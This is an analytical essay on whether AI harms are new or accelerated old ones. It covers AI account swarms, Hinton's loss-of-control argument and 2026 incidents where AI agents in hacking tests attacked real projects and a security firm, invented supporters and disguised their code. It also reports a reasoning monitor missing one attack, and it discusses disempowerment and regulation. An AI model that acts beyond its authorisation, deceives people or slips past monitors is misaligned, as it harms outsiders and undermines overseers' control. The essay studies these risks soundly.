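A false consensus is also harder to correct than a false factual claim. A fact-checker can establish that Ukraine's president did not buy two yachts, but can't disprove posts from a thousand fake accounts expressing lost faith in the courts, since each post is only an opinion. The deception is about who wrote the posts, so checking their content would not expose it.

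### Evidence that swarms exist

Most of the evidence concerns the components of a swarm. Marcus and colleagues cite an AI-enhanced, Russian-linked network of 968 X accounts posing as Americans, which the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024. They also cite a 2025 analysis in which about one in five accounts or posts in online discussion of major events was automated. The network shows that propagandists use AI to run fake accounts, but not that the accounts coordinated or learned from reactions. The one-in-five figure is weak evidence of swarms, because automated accounts include simple ones that only repeat a text.

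Two companies suggest where the technology is heading. Doublespeed, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, advertises a way to control thousands of social media accounts so that they look human. Leaked documents describe GoLaxy as a system that collects data on people and uses AI personas to influence them. These sources show what the companies want to sell or build, but they don't show how well it works.

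None of this evidence measures whether a swarm has changed what a community believes. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and expect platform design and public scepticism to affect them. The Iranian campaign's AI-written comments failed, but they were much cruder than a swarm, so their failure does not show that a real swarm would fail too.

### Scarce attention

A swarm of a thousand fake people has no influence if they talk only to one another. People's attention is limited, so a swarm cannot succeed through volume. This weakens the most alarming forecasts about national elections, though a swarm might get around the limit in several ways.

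Its accounts can like and share a post until a platform's algorithm recommends it to real users, as coordinated accounts seem to have done in Romania in 2024. They can also join groups where people are already paying attention. Thirty fake residents would go unnoticed in a national debate, but they would make up two-thirds of the commenters on a town's road plan if only 15 real people commented. Local politics, professional forums and consultations may therefore be at greater risk than presidential elections.

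A swarm can also target one person. Schroeder and colleagues warn of coordinated harassment that drives journalists or politicians out of public life before anyone can show that the critics were fake. Victims read the messages because the messages are about them. The AI agent that invented a supporter to pressure a software maintainer tried this tactic on a small scale.

The last way around the limit of human attention needs no human readers. A pro-Russian group of websites known as the Pravda network repeats the same articles across hundreds of addresses that few people visit. The articles seem to be meant for the programs that collect training text for language models, in the hope that chatbots will later repeat their claims. Schroeder and colleagues call this LLM grooming. AI companies can filter the text they collect to guard against it.

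### Does the old remedy still work?

As a practical test, these cases suggest that a harm has changed in kind when no affordable amount of the old remedy would help, or when using enough of it would itself do serious harm. If people can restore the remedy's effect by doing more of it, for instance by hiring more fact-checkers, the harm has changed only in degree.

| Harm | Old remedy | What it relied on | Does more of it work? |
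|---|---|---|---|
| Popular false stories | Check the ones that spread | Few stories reach many people | Mostly yes |
| Weak lawsuits | Fees and legal costs | Suing takes money and effort | Partly, but high fees shut out the poor |
| Biased hiring at one company | Apply to another | Employers judge separately | Not if they share a system |
| Impostors on the telephone | Recognise the voice | Few people can imitate a voice | No, but calling back on a known number does |
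| Networks of fake accounts | Search for identical posts | Operators copied text | No, because AI words each post differently |

The test avoids the old argument about whether a wrong is morally new. It also rightly distinguishes between harms that look alike. Fake news stories and fake crowds are both disinformation, but fact-checkers can still deal with many of the stories.

The test needs evidence of how well a remedy worked before AI, because if it never worked well, its failure now doesn't show that AI has changed the nature of the harm. The test's answer can also change as new remedies appear. Email made junk messages almost free to send, which made complaining to each sender futile, but automatic filters later removed most of the junk.

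Whether swarms turn out the same way depends on what replaces the search for identical posts. Marcus and colleagues want platforms to look for accounts whose behaviour matches too closely to be a coincidence, even if their words differ. This is hard because real protesters also act suddenly and together, and a swarm can learn to imitate them.

Another of the five proposals by Schroeder and colleagues is to make fake accounts expensive by requiring users to prove they are unique human beings, without revealing who they are, before they can reach a large audience. If each false or rented credential cost $20 (an invented price), 10,000 accounts would cost $200,000, and the operator would again need thousands of people to lend their identities, any of whom could expose the operation. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no official identification and that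 criminals can hijack verified accounts. Platforms also have a reason to delay adopting such checks, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures their income depends on.

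## Which AI risks have no human precedent, and how strong is the case for them?

Loss of control is the clearest example of a novel risk, because people have never had to contain something that could outthink them. The AI system would do things that nobody had planned, whereas even an AI swarm has an operator who decides what it is for.

No AI takeover has ever happened, so the case for this risk rests on an argument about what future systems will do. Researchers could check parts of that argument in 2026, after AI agents attacked people and companies that nobody had told them to attack. A separate worry is that familiar harms could add up to a catastrophe without any AI system seeking control.

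### Hinton's argument for loss of control

Hinton has made his argument in interviews and talks, where he rarely gives all of it at once. It has five steps.

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies of a digital system can share what each one learns | Observed during training |
| AI will come to outthink people | Observed in some fields, a forecast in general |
| Some AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with what people want | Observed within single tasks, a forecast for lasting goals |
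| Control helps with almost any goal, so these systems will seek it | A theoretical argument with some small-scale evidence |
| A system that persuades well will be hard to switch off | A forecast |

Copies of a neural network can share what they learn because their connections are identical. Companies usually train a large model by running many copies at once, each on different text. Each copy calculates how its connections should change, and the software averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so each one learns from the text the others processed. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired alike, so a surgeon has to teach an operation through explanation and practice. The University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* presents Hinton's view that digital intelligence may have an advantage over ours. Chatbots benefit less from sharing once they are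 in use, because companies normally keep their connections fixed between versions.

In 2023 CBS News reported that Hinton saw a good chance of AI reasoning better than people within five years. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 he expected AI to surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and to approach Einstein's level in about 20 years. Hinton compares language models to AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by imitating expert players, then far surpassed them by generating its own training data. A language model could do something similar by checking its own beliefs. If it reasons from some of them to a conclusion that contradicts another, at least one belief or inference is wrong, and training can use the contradiction to improve the model without any new text.

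This works best where something outside the model can show which belief was wrong, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Beliefs about politics can be consistent with each other and still be false. AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics since June that a decade now looks like a cautious estimate, but that progress may not carry over to running a company or an army.

AI systems that outthink people would not be dangerous if they reliably shared people's goals. Hinton doubts that they will, because companies are racing to build the most intelligent system and put little effort into making it care about people. He compares this to human evolution, in which competition between groups produced loyalty to one's own side and cruelty to others. The comparison is loose, since companies select models that customers will pay for, and customers do not want an assistant that works against them. But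 training also rewards models for finishing tasks, and a model can learn to finish them in ways nobody wanted, which would be enough for Hinton's argument.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts how beings would talk, not actual beings. The urgency would largely remain even if Hinton were wrong about this, though Lichtenberg thinks otherwise, because the argument depends on what AI systems do and not on what they experience. A program that only plays the part of a hacker can still break into a real company if it has working tools and an internet connection.

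Suppose a program has orders to keep a website online. More money, more servers and a way to prevent anyone from shutting the program down would all help, so it could seek them without enjoying power. Hinton's 2023 example of robots that set themselves the sub-goal of getting power follows the same reasoning. This reasoning shows that control would be useful, but not that a system will pursue it. An office worker could finish a report sooner by locking noisy colleagues out of the building, but hardly anyone does, because people have other goals and have learned to respect limits. Developers try to train similar restraint into AI.

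When Scott Pelley asked on CBS's 60 Minutes why people could not just turn off a malevolent system, Hinton said it would know how to manipulate them. He also worried that AI systems might escape control by writing code to modify themselves. The experiments on persuasion support his claim about manipulation only a little, since AI shifted the opinions of paid strangers by several points and most of the effect faded. To stay on, a system might have to persuade only one person, and it might have months to do so. But the people in charge of the switch could expect the attempt, and a company could let any one of several people turn the system off. A system may also be hard to switch off even if it persuades no one, because a bank or hospital can no longer work without it.

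Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent. For people to lose control in the way he describes, all four of the uncertain steps have to hold. If each has a 60 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or 13 per cent. At 80 per cent a step the result is 41 per cent, and at 40 per cent it is under 3. Hinton did not derive his figure this way, and extinction would need a further step, since a system could take control without killing everyone. But the calculation shows how people who disagree only moderately about each step can end up very far apart.

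### The attacks of 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AI agents in a hacking exercise were supposed to find a piece of data in a simulated network, but some had also acted against real people and organisations.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The most serious was Mythos 5's attack on a software project, which Christiano described at the Hinton Lectures. When someone publicly challenged its malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no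 resulting harm.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its hacking tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 was again responsible for the most serious incident. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In the process, it looked for money to pay for something it needed. Another model, Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise.

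Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that everything was simulated. It changed this view after further tests. Copies of Mythos 5 shown single pieces of evidence from the attack, without the rest of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the attack. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever justified continuing. When Anthropic edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that harm was more likely but usually attacked anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

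In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a similar inconsistency when they recreated the British incident in a simulation. They gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of this information, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people.

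This behaviour was common in the British exercise and rare elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. But when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, it found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. The results are compatible because most models have no reason to attack anyone in their usual tasks.

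### Hacking without a hacker

A human hacker could have carried out all of these attacks, so they are old harms if that means any harm people could have caused without AI. But they were not misuse, because no person chose the targets or wanted the result. UK AISI sees "a shift in the risk landscape", in which harm can come from agents that exceed their authority as well as from people who misuse AI.

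Software had hit unintended targets before. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a program that spread to thousands of computers and slowed many of them to a halt, which he apparently had not intended. But his program followed a fixed procedure and could not have argued with anyone who objected, whereas Mythos 5 responded to a reluctant maintainer by inventing people who supported its code.

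A closer comparison is a human security tester who finds a reason to think it is all right to break into systems the client never agreed to include. Nobody has counted how often this happens, so there is no human baseline. A client can dismiss such a tester and a court can convict one, but every copy of Mythos 5 has the same tendency, and the threat of prison does not deter it.

These attacks are better described as an old harm with a new cause than as AI accelerating a human harm, because there was no hacker whose work AI was speeding up.

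The incidents also give Hinton's argument some support. The models pursued their tasks in ways that the people who set them did not want. They sought money, accounts and helpers because these helped with the task, much as Hinton predicted. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the task in its four incidents, and no attempt to evade oversight. In the British case, no agent tried to break out of the test system, and the institute ended all the runs within about an hour of the alarm.

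However, somebody has to notice that a system needs switching off, and Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring programs were less reassuring. Programs that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a program that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the attack by Mythos 5, because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. This is a small example of an AI system getting past a supervisor through persuasion, although the supervisor was also an AI and there is no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to fool it.

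Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the year's incidents involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring. The lack of monitoring explains how the attacks reached real people, but not why the models attacked them. According to UK AISI, part of the reason is that in some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond it. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs where they had everything they needed. The institute had turned off some of the models' safeguards and had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use.

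Newer models behave better in tests. When Anthropic recreated part of its worst incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Anthropic's more recent models are more likely to suspect an alignment test, and models that suspect one generally do not attack. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

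### The case that AI is a normal technology

In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", meaning a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity. This is close to what Hinton means by "alien beings". They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

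In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found better ways to run them. They think many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles.

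The three researchers also think common tests give a misleading picture of progress. AI has advanced fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In one of their evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the weakest step in Hinton's argument is the one from outthinking people to controlling them. Intelligence does not bring power by itself. An AI system can spend money or operate machines only if someone has given it access or it has stolen it, so people can limit what it does even if they are unsure of its goals. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat alignment, the effort to make AI act as people intend, as one of several defences, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

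One reply is that slow institutions hold back AI's benefits more than they hold back attacks. Intruders, unlike drug companies, don't have to wait for permission, and Mythos 5 could attack a software project without the project first adopting the model or reorganising its work. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that code review is also an institution, and that it stopped the British attack. UK AISI agrees that human judgement and standard good practice prevented the worst outcomes, but says they did so only narrowly in several cases.

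Institutions can also react too slowly to prevent harm. Agents in the British exercise began acting against outsiders on 25 July, three days before anybody noticed. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, and the company discovered it in August. UK AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, so slow organisational change made AI more dangerous in that case.

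Researchers can measure part of what is in dispute. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models. If agents begin to produce research that experts accept, the gap between checkable and open-ended work will have narrowed, and AI may improve much faster. But clinical trials could still take as long as before, so the result would not settle how quickly the rest of society changes.

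### Could familiar harms add up to a catastrophe?

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, starts from assumptions that a supporter of the normal-technology view could accept. He assumes that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that people will be able to keep up with the pace of change, and that no AI agent will pursue its goal without limit. He argues that AI could still cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. If he is right, rejecting Hinton's argument is not enough to rule out such a catastrophe.

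His model makes three claims:

- AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and concentration of wealth.
- These harms will interact, and the damage will be much greater than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

The harms interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. Inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state, and repeated emergencies use up money and skilled staff. Rich people have less reason to act because they can pay for private hospitals and guarded housing. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

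Suppose a government can resolve 100 serious cases a month (all the numbers here are invented). Cyberattacks produce 60 cases and mass unemployment produces 30, so it copes. Disinformation then makes the public less cooperative, so the government can resolve only 70 cases a month and falls behind by 20. Any one or two of these harms would not have caused a backlog.

Harms can also feed back into one another. In Bales' example, disinformation damages the way society works and so raises unemployment, which leaves people alienated and more open to disinformation. If each turn of such a loop adds a share g of the harm from the previous turn, an initial harm h grows to a total of

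h / (1 − g)

The total is twice the initial harm if g is 0.5 and ten times as large if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the harm grows without limit. Bales worries most about loops that weaken slowly or not at all, where g is near or above 1. Nobody has measured g for the harms AI causes.

Bales describes three ways this could end in catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and keep it. AI systems could come to make so many decisions that nobody is in charge. Or an AI system could take over, as Hinton fears, because a weakened society failed to notice the danger or agree on what to do. The familiar harms would then have made that takeover, the novel harm, more likely.

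The argument is weakest where it moves from a severe crisis to a permanent one. Bales mentions the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, and the Covid pandemic, which at its peaks left British health services with little spare capacity. Society recovered from both, as it has from plagues and world wars. He admits this part of his case is speculative. He also leaves out benefits that might offset the harms, such as AI that defends computers better than it attacks them, because he wants to show only that the danger deserves study. His paper therefore gives no reason to think a polycrisis is likely.

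Bales notes that interactions can also reduce harm, for instance if a dramatic accident leads to more careful regulation. To test which effect is stronger, researchers could study places that suffer several AI harms at once. If those places did much worse than the separate effects seen elsewhere would suggest, that would support his model. There is little evidence for one of the model's main parts, because disinformation has probably had little effect on election results so far, as Bales acknowledges.

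### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risks from AI. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions to security, the economy and politics. These wear down society's resilience until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

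If a financial panic brought down a society that AI had weakened for 20 years, the panic might look like an ordinary one. Blaming it would be like blaming an ordinary lorry for the collapse of a bridge whose beams had been rusting for years. Bales regards Kasirzadeh's account and his own as complementary. He focuses on how harms worsen one another, while she pays more attention to the unnoticed loss of resilience before the final shock.

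The accumulative account holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it and there is a threshold beyond which repair is impossible. Both conditions are doubtful. After a serious cyberattack, companies usually fix the weakness that the attackers used, so a shock can leave them stronger. The threshold is also hard to test for, because a society that seems healthy might not have reached it yet.

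But researchers could test the account, because if resilience is falling, recovery from shocks of similar size should take longer and longer. They could track, for example, how long hospitals take to restore normal service after cyberattacks, or how long trust in an election office takes to recover after a false scandal. Longer recovery times in many areas would be a warning, while stable or shorter ones would count against the account.

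### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose power to AI without a takeover or a collapse, a process they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do people's work better and more cheaply, organisations will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

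Competition would make this hard to resist, since a company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind rivals that did not. Losses in one area would also spread to others. For example, people with less economic power would have less political influence, making it harder to pass laws that protect their incomes. Eventually they might be unable to regain control, even though no AI system had rebelled and each decision had seemed sensible to the person who made it.

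Bales calls a similar outcome systemic control loss and gives another reason to fear it. AI systems may work best when they pursue something easy to measure, which is often a rough guide to what people care about. An AI system in charge of economic policy could raise GDP by allowing heavy pollution that leaves people worse off. Governments already make this mistake, but a more capable system could make it on a larger scale.

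The argument's weakest assumption is that people lose their power over organisations that no longer need their work. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in democracies compete for their votes. People who had lost their jobs to AI could still vote, own shares and pass laws. But states that live off oil need little tax from their citizens, and many have largely ignored what their citizens want. Norway has remained a democracy, but it was already one when it found oil. This supports the view of Kapoor and colleagues that institutions matter a great deal, and suggests that they need to be strong before organisations stop needing people's work.

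Gradual disempowerment is also hard to classify as old or new. Machines have replaced workers for centuries, and a company that replaces some of its staff with an AI system is doing nothing unusual. But displaced workers have generally been needed for other work, and an economy that could run without people would have no precedent.

A fall in the share of national income that goes to workers would be weak evidence that people are losing control to AI, since it can have other causes and voters can correct it through taxes. The evidence would be stronger if governments that raised less of their revenue from wages also became less responsive to voters. The strongest evidence would be failed attempts to take decisions back from AI. If a tax office or an army could not do so because its staff had lost the skills or its rivals would gain too much, people would already have lost some control.

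## Do the two views call for different laws, and does one draw attention from the other?

The acceleration argument and Hinton's fear of losing control call for partly different laws. To reduce familiar harms, governments can enforce existing laws better, or make AI companies and platforms responsible for what people do with their tools. To keep AI systems under control, governments would have to test the most capable models before release, and perhaps slow the development of such models. Many critics also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The best experiments on public opinion do not support this, but they did not test the effect on funding or lawmakers' time.

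### Do extinction warnings distract the public?

Some critics who want governments to deal with present harms first also accuse people who warn of extinction of hindering that work. The journal *Nature* joined them in a 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention from present harms. Between February and June 2024, they showed some participants five news items that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the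 style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, or how great their impact would be.

Reading the items about catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which they considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

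One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the news items had no effect. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

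This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not stop people worrying about bias or lost jobs. Years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm a nine, whereas a parliament has limited time, and the time it spends on one bill is not available for another.

Extinction may not be a very effective subject for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that warnings of extinction have not led to sustained public action.

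### Funding, lawmakers' time and lobbying

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. There is much less evidence about these.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each premise of the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside the extinction debate. But interest in AI in general grew after ChatGPT, and present harms might have received even more attention without the talk of extinction, so a before-and-after comparison cannot settle the question.

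Crooked Timber's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) argued that the extinction debate had crowded out a warning by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about AI that poses as people, partly because the extinction debate was "much better funded". Testing this would require comparing spending on each kind of risk and checking whether money spent on one would otherwise have gone to the other. A donor who funds extinction research might otherwise have given to malaria research rather than to work on biased hiring.

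Recent lawmaking does not fit well with the charge that one view draws attention from the other. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for hiring software and other high-risk AI, which was a setback for protection against present harms. But Michael McNamara, who helped steer the change through the European Parliament, said it was about "establishing legal certainty by extending certain timelines", according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The same law also addressed a present harm by banning AI tools that undress people in photographs.

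Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that US AI legislation had largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump in opposing regulation. One of the few federal laws to pass, the Take It Down Act of 2025, concerns a present harm, the publication of intimate images without consent.

Lobbying gives the charge more support. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's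 controls. The government could not have used the bill to block a hiring system that wrongly rejected a million people.

The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. States have made most of the American rules on AI, so a law about catastrophes could weaken protection against present harms. The extent would depend on which state laws the final text overrode.

However, some of the draft's fiercest critics were people who worry about catastrophe, and here they were opposing a company's interests. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, and thought it might make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft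 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### Old laws for old harms

If AI only makes an old harm more common, the law against that harm still applies, and governments may mainly need more investigators. American judges are applying long-standing discrimination law to Workday's hiring software. The consultant behind the fake Biden phone calls in New Hampshire received a federal fine under rules that predate voice cloning, but a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

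Another weakness of discrimination law is that rejected applicants rarely know why an employer rejected them. The EU's AI Act is meant to make bias easier to find. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that an amendment published nine days earlier postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in hiring, education and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Members of the European Parliament had proposed both dates in March, according to Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. An applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 can still sue under older discrimination law, but may not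 have the records to prove the case.

### Banning the tool

Punishing whoever makes a fake sexual image works less well when any teenager with a phone can make one, so the EU has targeted the software. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Companies must also build in safeguards, such as ways to detect abuse, before they put a system on the EU market, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

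Nine of the ten leading "nudification" sites were still online on the afternoon the EU ban took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) attributes the count to a German think tank working for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Much enforcement remains to be done, though a first-day count is too early to show that the ban has failed.

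The only site that seemed to have disappeared was governed by the law of Estonia, an EU country. To deal with sites run from elsewhere, regulators will probably have to press companies within their reach, such as those that run app stores and search engines. The European Commission has already asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to stop these tools from spreading. This will not stop someone who already has an open model on their own computer.

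### Labels and proof of origin

Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required labels on deepfakes, though it has not banned them in general. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that chatbots must tell users they are dealing with AI, and that AI-made content must carry marks that software can read. Image generators and similar systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

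Labels work best when the person using the AI does not intend to deceive anyone. A propagandist can use an open model that adds no marks, and viewers used to seeing labels on AI pictures may then assume that an unlabelled one is genuine. Marks that only software can read are useless unless platforms check for them. Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not recognise even pictures they had generated themselves.

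Hinton's preferred remedy is a code that links a political video to the same video on a trusted website, such as the candidate's own. This avoids some of these problems because a forger cannot put a fake on the candidate's site. But it protects only people who publish through such a site. A bystander who films police beating someone usually has no trusted website, and officials could dismiss the recording because it has no code.

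Hinton has also suggested inoculating the public against fake videos before elections, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*. This would mean showing people convincing fakes and then revealing that they are fake. It could make viewers more careful, but people who learn only that any video may be fake will also find it easier to dismiss a real one.

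### Hinton's comparison with counterfeit money

In Toronto in 2023, Hinton pointed out that governments make it a crime to knowingly use or keep counterfeit money. CTV News reported that he wanted something similar for deliberately misleading AI-generated content, but was unsure whether it was possible.

His doubt was justified. Only a few authorised banks may issue banknotes, and a shopkeeper can check a suspicious note for known security features. No authority issues true statements that a video can be checked against. A court would have to decide what the video claims, whether the claim is false, and whether the accused knew it was false. Most people who forward a fake probably believe it, so the law would not apply to them.

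Finding the fakes would also be difficult. Suppose a platform has a million videos, of which 1 per cent are deceptive fakes, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other videos. It flags 9,500 fakes and 19,800 other videos, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Even a detector that always identified AI-made material could not tell whether it was deceptive. An AI-made handshake in a campaign advertisement may mislead nobody, while an old photograph with a false caption may mislead many people. Under Hinton's proposal, a forgery made with AI would be a crime, but the same forgery made in Photoshop might not be.

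A fake video can be satire or fiction, whereas counterfeit money has almost no honest use. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, partly out of concern about giving the government a broad power to punish lies. The authoritarian leaders Hinton worries about could easily abuse such a power. Laws against fraud and defamation are safer because they generally require a particular victim and kind of harm.

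Dennett made the same comparison in 2023, but about AI that poses as people. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his call to outlaw the creation of "counterfeit people". The comparison works better here, because a court can establish whether a person or a program runs an account without judging whether its opinions are true. The EU's rule that chatbots must identify themselves is a mild version of the ban Dennett wanted. But the operator of an AI swarm would ignore the rule, so platforms would still need a way to find the swarm's accounts.

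### Amodei's plan for the most capable models

None of these measures would have stopped Mythos 5 from attacking a software project. To prevent harm that no user intends, governments would have to regulate how companies build and test their most capable models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed such a law on 30 November. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, named five elements:

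- risk assessments by the companies
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance
- control over the pace at which the most capable models advance.

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen also report that Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or releases. A wait would give testers time to find a dangerous tendency before the model influences its successor. But Anthropic took from January until August to discover one of its own hacking incidents, so 90 days may not always be enough.

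Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei suggests for the law.

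None of the plan was law in early December 2026. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with annual sales of $20 billion, and 40 per cent at one with $50 million.

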